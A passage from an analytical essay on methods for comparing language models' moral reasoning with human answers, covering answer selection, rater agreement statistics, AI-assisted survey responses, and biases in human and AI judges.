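Kilov and colleagues suspected that the cases had made the task too easy. Published dilemmas usually leave out details that don't matter, use words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal what is at stake, and end with a choice between two actions.

For the second experiment, the team took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. An independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. In one of them, Ethan, who volunteers at a cat rescue, inspects the home of someone who wants to adopt a cat. It is a warm day after rain, a train passes and dogs bark. The floors are covered in boxes, and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not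 to mention what he saw to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do next. To answer well, a respondent has to notice that the children may need help, although the story seems to be about a cat.

Twenty-two new lay writers and 12 philosophers wrote answers, and 586 new raters compared them with the models' answers. The table shows the results for identifying the morally important features. β is the Bradley–Terry strength relative to the lay answers, and the percentage is the corresponding win rate against them.

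| Source | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
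| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

On the new cases, Claude and Gemini also scored lower than the lay answers on weighing the features (β = −0.34 and −0.17). No model differed significantly from the lay answers on giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini scored higher on identifying missing information.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the models struggled when they had to find the relevant features themselves. That is plausible, but the lay writers and the raters changed along with the stories. Most of the first group of raters lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% of the second lived in the United Kingdom. Because β is measured relative to the lay answers, better lay answers would lower every model's score even if the models had done just as well as before.

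Better lay answers do not seem to be the whole explanation. Claude fell by 0.49 and DeepSeek by 0.31, but a change in the reference alone should have lowered both by about the same amount. The lay answers also gained little on giving reasons and reaching conclusions, where generally better answers should have gained too. A firmer test would use two versions of each story, with and without the irrelevant detail, and assign writers and raters to them at random. It would also have someone other than GPT-4o do the rewriting, since a model may more easily recognize distractions that it wrote itself.

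Kilov and colleagues had also predicted that raters would prefer the philosophers' answers to the lay people's, but they found no significant difference on any of the five questions. One possible explanation is that people of normal intelligence have moral insight as well as brilliant ones, as Rawls assumed. Other explanations are just as likely. The form left little room for the long arguments that philosophers are trained to build and test, and the comparison used only 12 philosophers' answers, written by nine people. More raters would make the ratings of those 12 answers more precise, but would not make the answers more representative of philosophers.

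### What happens when researchers pick the best answer

Kilov and colleagues also had fewer answers from philosophers than from lay people to choose from. For each case, they picked the best of three philosophers' answers and the best of four to six lay answers. Aharoni and colleagues predicted that people couldn't tell GPT-4's passages from students' passages, and they picked the best of 68 students' passages to make that prediction more likely to fail.

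Neither team did the same for the models. Aharoni and colleagues reasoned that training on a huge amount of human text was already a kind of selection, so they kept GPT-4's first response to each case. In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues generated five answers from each model, found them largely alike, and used the first.

A simple calculation illustrates how much selection can matter. Suppose that the quality of the answers to a case follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the researchers always recognize the best of *n* answers. On average, the best one then lies above the mean by

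E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where the distance is in standard deviations (about two-thirds of answers lie within one standard deviation of the mean). φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at quality *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of answers below it. Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) is therefore the probability that all the other answers are worse.

| Writers | Answers to choose from | Average height of the best one above the mean |
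|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 3 | 0.85 |
| Lay people | 4 | 1.03 |
| Lay people | 5 | 1.16 |
| Lay people | 6 | 1.27 |
| Students | 68 | about 2.4 |

If answers averaged 4 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, the best of three would average 4.85 and the best of 68 about 6.4. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured the spread of quality in these studies and no researcher can pick the best answer every time. If the researchers' scores correlated at only 0.5 with the quality raters perceive, the advantages over the average would be half as large.

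Even so, by this calculation, selection alone would give the lay people an advantage of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations over the philosophers. If philosophers' answers were really 0.3 standard deviations better and raters always chose the better text, a randomly chosen philosopher would beat a randomly chosen lay person about 58% of the time, which is as high as GPT-4o's best result. Kilov and colleagues' selection could have hidden a difference of that size.

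The calculation also affects the main result of the second experiment, in which Claude won 41% of its comparisons against the best of about five lay answers. If Claude's quality were constant and raters always chose the better text, Claude would need to beat a random lay answer about 84% of the time to do this, because it has to be better than all five at once and 0.84⁵ is about 0.42. Real raters are inconsistent, so the true figure is probably much lower. But a model can lose to the selected answers and still write better ones than most of the lay people did, in which case "worse than humans" would be a misleading summary.

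Other studies select human answers less visibly. Choi and colleagues discarded human proposals that didn't meet their definitions. The columnist's advice was a single published answer to each letter, but a newspaper had chosen him to write it. By contrast, *GAIN* (2026) kept all 8,400 human decisions, from seven people for each of 1,200 workplace scenarios where following a rule conflicts with a goal. Keeping every answer preserves the disagreement that selection removes, though it is easier when people press a button than when they write an essay.

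### Time and pay

The human reference answer is better than a typical one because it was selected, but worse than its writer could have produced with more time. Kilov and colleagues excluded lay responses that gave only one or two words per question. The students had to write only about 25 words per passage. Choosing the best of five hurried answers removes the careless ones, but the person who wrote the best one may still have spent very little time on the case, whereas Carol's friend might think about her problem for a week.

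Paying people for quality may improve their answers a little. In *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions alone and with a chatbot, one pilot rewarded correct answers and another did not. Accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons, when chance would give 13 or 14. A moral dilemma has no correct answer to reward, so a researcher could instead pay a bonus to writers whose answers do well in blind ratings, but this would encourage persuasive writing as well as careful thought.

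Researchers in other fields have paid for much more effort. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online fact-checkers earned £15 an hour and completed an average of 18 items in about 53 minutes, or about three minutes per item. Both count as human baselines, but readers can't tell how different they are without knowing the time involved. Half an hour per answer to a moral dilemma would be a modest request, and would still allow more thought than most people give to written survey answers.

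### Human answers written with AI

People paid to write answers can ask a chatbot to write them. If a "human" answer came partly from a model, the study compares one model with another and reports the result as a comparison with people. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn that contrasts between human and machine behaviour may already rest on such data. One of their own participants answered an open question with "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

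Estimates of how often this happens differ enormously:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Participants' own reports, from a popular online platform | 34% had used a language model to help with open-ended questions |
| Copying or pasting in a pilot study on Prolific | 45% did one or both, an upper limit on AI use |
| Suspicious copying and pasting, or an admission, in a survey on Prolific | 8% |
| The same survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 83.7% |

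The first figure comes from Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and the second from Rilla and colleagues. In their main study, after they blocked pasting and added tests for automated programs, only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The other two figures come from Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, who ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They had about 50 participants on each platform, so the 8% on Prolific was four people, and they could not confirm who had used AI.

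The largest body of evidence suggests that AI-assisted submissions are rare on Prolific, where Kilov and colleagues recruited. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) combined a survey of 2,500 workers with ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users and linked to 712,930 of their submissions. It concludes that a small number of workers produce a disproportionate share of AI-assisted submissions, and that researchers routinely approve such submissions. A low rate is compatible with the 34% because the 408 users averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a worker could use ChatGPT a dozen times and still do more than 99% of the work unaided. However, the histories don't cover other chatbots. Many submissions also presumably required no writing, so the rate for moral essays could be much higher than the rate for all tasks.

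Fully automated participants seem to be a smaller problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found that 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk were automated, compared with 1% or fewer on the other platforms. It also found signs that people were using language models to improve their answers, especially to open-ended or difficult questions, and writing about a moral dilemma is both open-ended and difficult.

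Even a low rate of AI use among lay writers matters more when researchers select which answers to use. Kilov and colleagues preferred the lay answer with the most extensive and persuasive justification, which would favor answers written with a chatbot's help. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to a typical open question had a median of 31 words and four themes, against 12 words and one theme for the others. If 8% of answers involve AI, the chance that a set of five includes at least one is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. A researcher who always preferred the AI-assisted answer would then choose one in about four of the 12 cases. This is a worst case based on another survey's rate, and nothing shows that it happened. But Kilov and colleagues mention no check for AI use by their lay writers, and any AI-assisted answers would have made the human answers more like the model answers they were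 compared with.

Researchers don't always catch or remove such answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers said they had seen AI-generated answers. Six of the 44 had kept them in the data without special treatment.

Asking people not to use AI is easy and may work. When Xu and Malkin tried this with another 50 people on Prolific, their checks flagged nobody, though a drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste is less reliable. When they did this on Mechanical Turk, they got many useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The *ABC-Bench* team told its biologists not to use AI, took screenshots while they worked, and compared their submissions with answers from models. A supervised session is the safest option for a small set of moral cases,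 because a study needs only a few dozen good texts.

A researcher could also let the people who write the human answers use AI. The fact-checkers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Answers written this way represent a person with ordinary tools, which may be what Carol's friend is by now. But comparing a model with people who use AI is a different test from comparing it with people who don't, so readers need to know which one the researcher ran.

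### What a defensible reference would report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that reports on AI models sometimes describe a score as "above human average" without defining the human expertise behind it. Their reporting standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its questions about human baselines apply equally well to moral reasoning. These questions cover who the participants were, how the researchers recruited them, how well they performed, how their test differed from the model's, and what the researchers did to get the participants' best work.

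A study that uses written human answers as the standard for moral reasoning should report how much time the writers had and how much they used, what they were paid and for what, and whether they could use AI. It should also report how many answers the researchers collected for each case and how they chose among them. Researchers should select human and model answers the same way, comparing a randomly chosen human answer with the model's first answer, or the best of five human answers with the model's best of five.

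Comparing a model's answer with a range of human answers is at least as informative as comparing it with the best one. Suppose 20 people who meet Rawls's description each spend half an hour on Carol's case, and raters compare the model's answer with all 20. A result such as "preferred to 14 of the 20", or 70%, shows where the model ranks among thoughtful people, and the researcher can still report how it did against the best of them. With only 20 writers, that 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, even with thousands of raters. More writers or more cases would reduce the margin.

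## Whose judgement counts, and how far judges agree

Researchers can ask the general public, people who have faced a similar decision, moral philosophers, clergy or AI judges to rate the answers. A model whose answers the public prefers to those of 14 out of 20 thoughtful people might do worse if philosophers rated it, or better if another language model did. There is a reasonable case for using each kind of rater, and a serious objection to each.

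### The public and the people who have to decide

Members of the public are the people who will read a chatbot's advice, and researchers can recruit hundreds of them with many different moral views. But most have no practice in analysing arguments and could easily miss a false premise in a fluent answer. People also accept a chatbot's moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, and *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, found the same for advice that participants thought came from a human. Still, deciding whether to take advice is a different task from comparing two arguments, and people may look harder at the reasons when asked to.

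Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) argue in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* that the ideal judge is the person who faces the dilemma, because most dilemmas have no single best solution. Carol knows things that no short description includes, such as how Denise has taken bad news before, and she has to live with the result. But she also has an interest in the answer, and if she dreads the conversation, she may overrate how useful it is to be told to keep quiet. This is why Rawls wanted judges with nothing to gain or fear. Carol is also only one rater. Terwiesch and Meincke used anonymous letters to a newspaper, so they couldn't ask the letter writers to judge the advice and asked other people to imagine having the problem.

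A researcher could instead recruit people who once had to decide whether to tell a friend about an affair, along with people who were once in Denise's position. They would know what such a decision is like without having a stake in this one. Any disagreement among them would also be worth reporting.

### Whether moral expertise exists, and who can recognize it

Moral philosophers spend years learning to notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, or when a principle that sounds right would have terrible results in another case. People often object that they still disagree about which moral theory is correct, but that matters less if their job is to rate reasoning. Two philosophers who disagree about whether Carol should speak can agree that "secrets always come out" is a bad reason for speaking. Their skill with arguments is a weaker reason to trust them on what Carol should do, since that also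 depends on understanding people like Denise.

Clergy often have that understanding. A pastor or rabbi may hear about marriages, debts and quarrels for decades and see how people's decisions turned out. But clergy also speak for a tradition. A priest who believes that marriage is permanent may judge advice to Carol partly by whether it protects the marriage, and someone outside the faith has no reason to accept that standard. A panel could include clergy from several faiths, but they might then disagree as much as the public does.

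Even if some people are moral experts, others may not be able to tell who they are. Carol can recognize a good plumber without knowing any plumbing, because she can see whether the leak stops. Moral advice has no equivalent test. If she follows advice to tell Denise and the friendship ends, the advice may still have been right. She could look for indirect signs, such as whether an adviser gets the facts straight, answers objections and treats similar cases alike. But a charlatan can imitate some of these, and the respect of other experts helps only if she already knows who the experts are.

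The same problem affects ratings. Kilov and colleagues' lay raters saw no significant difference between philosophers' and lay people's answers. Either the philosophers had reasoned no better, or the raters had failed to notice that they had. Asking philosophers to rate the same pairs wouldn't settle this, because they might prefer the way philosophers write. A better test would be to plant definite faults in some answers, such as a misread fact or a recommendation that contradicts the reasons given for it, and see which raters catch them. This would work because people can accept that these are faults whatever moral theory they hold.

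### The Wharton comparison

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked three groups about the same advice. They ran the comparison in September and October 2023, using 20 dilemmas published that year in The Ethicist and the replies of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In one letter, a man says he has hidden a $25,000-a-month trust fund from his spouse throughout their ten-year marriage. GPT-4 pointed out that the spouse, a doctor who works long hours, might have chosen to work less, and encouraged him to tell the truth.

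The researchers used a version of GPT-4 with no training data from after September 2021, so the data couldn't have included the letters or Appiah's replies. To match his style, they gave it one sample of his writing and adjusted the prompt until its replies were similar to his in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. The researchers generated only one GPT-4 reply to each letter.

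The raters were 100 people from Prolific, 18 experts, and 69 MBA students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The experts were four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics, and 17 of the 18 responded. The Prolific participants received $15 each and the experts $250, while the students volunteered. Some raters in each group saw one reply at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. None of the raters knew who or what had written the replies.

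The average scores below come from Terwiesch and Meincke's early account of the experiment, and the percentages come from the published article. The 95% confidence intervals are converted from the article's log-odds.

| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices in favour of GPT-4 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% | 43–60% |
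| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% | 34–75% |

Across all three groups, raters chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Only the online participants showed a clear preference when the groups were analysed separately. In a later blind test, 212 online participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time.

The scores were tied even among the online participants, although others from the same platform preferred GPT-4 when they had to choose. Differences between generous and harsh raters can hide a slight preference on a seven-point scale, and seeing both replies may help people notice features they would miss in a single one.

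None of the groups spent long on the task. Online participants who compared pairs took a median of 29 minutes for about ten dilemmas and a short survey, or under three minutes per dilemma. Reading the two replies, without the letter, takes about 2.8 minutes at 240 words a minute. The experts took a median of 39 minutes, which left them perhaps a minute per dilemma, after reading the replies, to read the letter and think.

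The MBA students are also an odd group for testing whether experience matters. Meincke and colleagues included them as future business leaders trained to make complex decisions, but most of the letters were about family and friends, and practice in running a company is not much help in deciding, for example, whether to tell a friend's family about her health.

### What the expert panel can show

Meincke told Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that the experts are "probably the gold standard" because they think about ethical problems all the time. But only 11 of them compared pairs, making 110 choices in total. The interval for how often they preferred GPT-4 runs from 34% to 75%, so they might really prefer Appiah about two-thirds of the time or GPT-4 three-quarters of the time.

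The margin of error for the 110 choices was about 20 percentage points, roughly what 23 independent choices would give. It would have been about 9 points if all 110 had been independent, but choices by the same expert tend to resemble each other, as do choices about the same letter. A larger study would therefore gain more from adding experts than from asking the same ones about more letters.

The other six experts gave 60 scores. Even if these were independent and split evenly between the two sources, the difference between the averages would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts judged the two kinds of advice "equally valuable", but a panel this small could easily miss a real difference. The panel is also too small to show whether experts differ from the public, since the difference between 55.5% and 59.6% is well within the margin of error.

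The panel does provide useful evidence that trained ethicists don't find GPT-4's advice obviously worthless. The experts gave a 6 or a 7 to 37% of all the replies they scored, and several said they found it hard to guess which were AI-generated.

The study provides little evidence about clergy. Only five took part, divided between the two rating methods, and the published results combine them with the academics. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited the experts mainly through their own networks and acknowledge an implicit bias against other religions and experts outside universities. They doubt that another panel would have given fundamentally different results, but there were too few experts to check this well.

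### What 72% agreement means

Kilov and colleagues measured agreement among their raters by calculating the share who chose the more popular answer, for each question about each pair of answers to a case. This majority share averaged 72.4% in the first experiment and 73.4% in the second.

That sounds like strong agreement, but random choices would also produce a majority share well above 50%, because the majority is whichever side turns out to be larger. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose an answer. Half the time they match, for a majority share of 100%, and half the time they split, for a share of 50%. The average is 75%, although neither has even read the answers. The figure falls as the number of raters rises, but slowly. With eight raters choosing at random, the possible splits are:

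| Split | Probability | Majority share |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 7–1 | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| 6–2 | 21.9% | 75% |
| 5–3 | 43.8% | 62.5% |
| 4–4 | 27.3% | 50% |

Multiplying each share by its probability and adding the results gives 63.7%. For any even number of raters *n*, the expected majority share under random choice is

1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2^(*n*+1)

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the raters. With 12 raters, that is 1/2 + 924/8,192, or 61.3%.

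Kilov and colleagues planned for eight raters per comparison but recruited more. The first experiment had 252 comparisons, each between two answers to the same case, and 590 people judged five each, for an average of 11.7 raters per comparison. The second experiment averaged about 8.7. With that many raters, chance alone would produce about 61% agreement in the first experiment and 64% in the second. Actual agreement was about 11 and 10 percentage points higher. Because having fewer raters raises the agreement expected by chance, the slightly higher raw agreement in the second experiment isn't evidence that its raters agreed more closely.

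They did compare their results with simulated random choices, and found a probability below 0.001 that chance would produce so much agreement. This rules out pure guessing but doesn't show how strongly the raters agreed. For that, it helps to ask how often two raters picked at random would choose the same answer. If six of eight raters choose one answer, the majority share is 75%. But those eight people form 28 pairs, and only 16 of the pairs agree (15 among the six and one between the other two), which is 57%. In general,

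agreement between two raters = (*n*[*s*² + (1 − *s*)²] − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *s* is the majority share. The average of *s*² is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, and Kilov and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.144 and 0.148. If every comparison had the same number of raters, two raters would agree about 61% of the time in both experiments, when chance would give 50%.

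So two people who compared the same answers would disagree roughly four times in ten. Even careful raters can be expected to split when two answers are about equally good. Hundreds of raters can still reveal a small average preference, but one person's choice is weak evidence of which answer is better. A developer who asks three colleagues to compare two answers about Carol can't rely on a 2–1 vote.

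Correcting for chance can also make agreement look too weak. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Almost all their quality scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so they would often have matched by chance. A standard measure that corrects for this put their agreement on comprehensiveness at only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet all three ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order. Readers therefore need the raw scores as well as a measure of agreement.

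### How raters' own moral views enter

Someone who thinks Carol should tell Denise will probably be more impressed by an argument for telling her. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the 501 Americans who rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations above other people's also agreed with its assessments more often. They may have liked the reasoning because they already agreed, or the reasoning may have persuaded them.

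*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* is more informative because its experiment varied the recommendation. Participants found intuitive recommendations more credible than counterintuitive ones, whether the advice supposedly came from a nurse or from either of two AI sources. The source mattered less than the recommendation. People may well judge moral advice the same way. Myers and Everett found that people trust AI advisers less when their decisions are characteristically utilitarian, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*.

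A modest bias of this kind could produce a result as large as Wharton's. Suppose two answers about Carol are equally well argued, but one advises her to speak and the other to stay silent. If 70% of raters already think she should speak, and all raters choose the answer they agree with 80% of the time, the advice to speak will win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons. A model that was good at guessing the popular verdict could win this way without reasoning any better. Appiah suggested something similar. Terwiesch, who had written to him, told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its having found a "cultural average".

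Researchers can measure how much raters favour answers they agree with by asking for each rater's own verdict before showing the answers, then reporting the results separately for raters who agree and disagree with each answer. If a multi-perspective answer also wins among raters who reject its conclusion, that is much better evidence of good reasoning.

The popular verdict depends on where the raters live. About 98% of the raters in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment lived in the United States, Canada, Australia or the United Kingdom, as did 99% in the second. One case was about Rajesh, a teacher in northern India who eats meat. His prospective landlord will let him eat it at home if he hides it from his strictly vegetarian neighbours. A rater in Toronto might see this as a question of personal freedom, while one of the neighbours might see it as deceit. Only 13 of the 590 raters lived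 in India, and each rater saw five of the 12 cases, so about five raters in India would have judged this one.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) shows that wider samples are possible, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The study measured trust and changes of mind but not the quality of reasoning, which a similar sample would still have to rate.

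Averages can also hide strong disagreement. If half the raters give an answer 7 because it told Carol a hard truth and half give it 1 because it was harsh, it averages 4, the same as an answer everyone finds mediocre. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that averaging penalizes controversial advice, and suggest that someone might gain more from two pieces of advice rated 1 and 7 than from one rated 5. Carol could ignore the bad one, but only if she can tell which one it is, so their point supports offering several views more than it supports trusting any one of them.

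Using the majority's verdict as the standard has a similar drawback. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats the majority label of three annotators as a practical benchmark, not as moral truth, and leaves out items with no usable majority. This is reasonable for measuring agreement with a majority, but it removes some of the cases that divide people most. Russo and colleagues found that models' judgements matched people's much less closely as human disagreement increased, and people presumably most want advice on the cases where they disagree. A rating study should therefore report the spread of scores on each case as well as the average.

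### AI judges

An AI judge can assess thousands of answers without fatigue, and MoReBench's judge made more than 7,000 decisions for under $2. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns against treating AI scores on moral questions as objective truth, because they reflect standards embedded in the models. It gives a similar warning about human ratings, and its own raters were all graduate students.

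AI judges are fairly good at reading what a moral answer recommends. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared their readings with a human check on deliberately difficult answers. A judge from Anthropic's Opus line agreed with the human reading on 87.9% of 116 answers, and one of OpenAI's GPT models agreed on 78.3% of 120. When both the human and the AI found a definite verdict, Opus disagreed with the human about what it was in none of 91 cases, and GPT in one of 83. Almost all the disagreements were about whether the answer had reached a verdict. So an AI judge is least dependable when checking whether a multi-perspective answer commits to a recommendation or merely lists views.

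Judging the quality of reasoning is harder. In the study of human rights cases, each AI judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of the three human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models grade AI answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and all the models gave higher scores than the human examiners did. GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to the examiners', but it rated the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic much more highly than they did and overlooked many of the weaknesses they had listed. Moral arguments may be even harder to grade than these legal texts because there is no statute to check them against.

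Using several AI judges may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

| What they rated | Two humans | Two AI judges | A human and an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
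| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the two more subjective questions, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The AI judges seem to share standards that people don't. Averaging the ratings of more AI judges brought the result closer to those standards, but not to the human ratings. The gap between AI judges and people was much smaller on checkable requirements. Moral reasoning has few of these, so a panel of AI judges that all prefer the same advice for Carol could still disagree with human raters.

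Mukherjee and colleagues also show how a researcher could accidentally make an AI judge look better than a person. On checkable requirements, the AI judges' average correlation with a single human rater was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two people. Their correlation with the average of all three raters was 0.519, which is higher than 0.474 only because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks and makes the ratings easier to match. A fair comparison tests a person and an AI judge against the same other raters.

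AI judges may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same bias even when judges used written rubrics, and it was stronger when the judge recognized an answer as its own.

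Models may prefer their own answers because the style is familiar. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognize. In blind judging, the preference disappeared. When the researchers labelled the sets, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. Hiding the author is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough for moral answers, which do have a style. Researchers can also avoid using a judge from the same family as any model that wrote an answer.

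AI judges can also prefer an answer because it comes first or last. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this preference can amount to 10 to 15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and record a tie if its choice changes.

Length bias is harder to correct than order bias, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found them even more vulnerable to wordiness than to order. They tended to prefer a longer version of an answer that said the same thing. Researchers can set the same word limit for both answers, and can also add padded copies of some answers to measure how much the judge rewards length.

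AI judges may also overlook faulty steps when the conclusion is right, which is a more serious problem for moral reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as one of their biases. A judge with this bias could give full marks to the chatbot that told Carol to speak because secrets always come out.

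## How style and beliefs about the author change ratings

Human raters can also rate a bad argument highly, especially if it is well written. A rater who prefers a chatbot's advice to a friend's may be responding to its reasons, wording or length, or to a guess about who wrote it, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Style in the student study

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a response in the journal that published the student study, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its writing style. The student study's data make this a serious possibility. GPT-4's passages were about 80 characters longer on average, and participants judged them more rational. When participants later explained how they had picked out the chatbot's passages, 68% said at least once that a passage seemed more rational or less emotional than the student's.

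The two passages about the robbery show how hard it is to separate style from reasons. GPT-4's passage is about 90 characters longer than the student's and introduces its second point with "Additionally". It uses "autonomy", a more impressive word than the student's "hurt", but it also appeals to rights, a reason the student didn't give. A rater could have preferred GPT-4's passage for its style or for this added reason.

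Language models often write about morality in this way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified their explanations using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most human adults reason at Stage 4, which emphasizes law and social order, but the models' explanations clustered at Stages 5 and 6, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles. These explanations may reflect how a model reached its answer, or they may be a learned way of talking. An appeal to autonomy can be a good reason either way, so the distinction matters more for judging the model's competence than for judging the passage.

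Aharoni and colleagues varied the line spacing in their survey to make the difference in length less noticeable. They chose not to match the lengths exactly, because a strict limit might have made GPT-4's writing less typical. They acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate, since readers infer meaning from word choice. Their suggestions for future studies include collecting moral responses in a form other than language, such as illustrations.

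Raters' own explanations don't settle the matter. In the student study, 37% of participants said grammar distinguished the two kinds of passage, although the researchers had corrected the grammar in both. Some differences may have remained after the corrections, or participants may have named a feature they expected to find. Another 40% mentioned the variety of reasons. The researchers had also planned to count comments about multiple perspectives, but dropped this category before the analysis because it didn't fit a coding scheme built on opposites, such as formal and casual.

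The first Wharton experiment is evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4's replies were slightly shorter than Appiah's and imitated his style, yet raters chose them 57% of the time. GPT-4 may still have been the more persuasive writer, since copying a columnist's paragraphing doesn't necessarily make the two texts equally smooth.

### Raters who guess the author

Raters may also respond to who they think wrote an answer. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no judgements with short justifications from 30 people and two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some of the 60 scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The others were either "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as in diverting a runaway boxcar, or "personal" ones, where the harm is direct, as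 in pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The raters were 230 other people, who knew that AI had written some of the answers. Each read 45 or 46 answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the judgement and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from the newer davinci-003.

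The table shows whose answers the raters agreed with more, first by the real author and then by the author they guessed. It combines the davinci-002 and davinci-003 groups and gives effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Scenarios | By real author | By guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | People (0.58) | People (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemmas | No significant difference | People (0.31) |
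| Personal dilemmas | AI (0.49) | People (0.50) |

Overall, raters did not prefer the human answers, but they agreed less with answers they believed were written by AI, regardless of who wrote them. In the personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the AI answers, and also more with the answers they thought people had written. This can happen if raters mistake many of the AI answers they like for human ones.

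Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, perhaps because people favour their own group. However, the raters guessed who wrote each answer, so their opinion of an answer may have shaped the guess. Someone who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. In the personal dilemmas, the effect was large for davinci-002 (0.84) but small and not statistically significant for davinci-003 (0.11).

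Raters may have preferred the AI answers to the personal dilemmas mainly because they agreed with the verdicts, rather than because of the reasoning. The preference was significant only for davinci-003, which endorsed the harmful act less often than the human writers did. Raters often rejected such acts too, and half of the agreement score depended on the yes-or-no judgement. A study of moral reasoning should therefore report agreement with the verdict and approval of the reasons separately.

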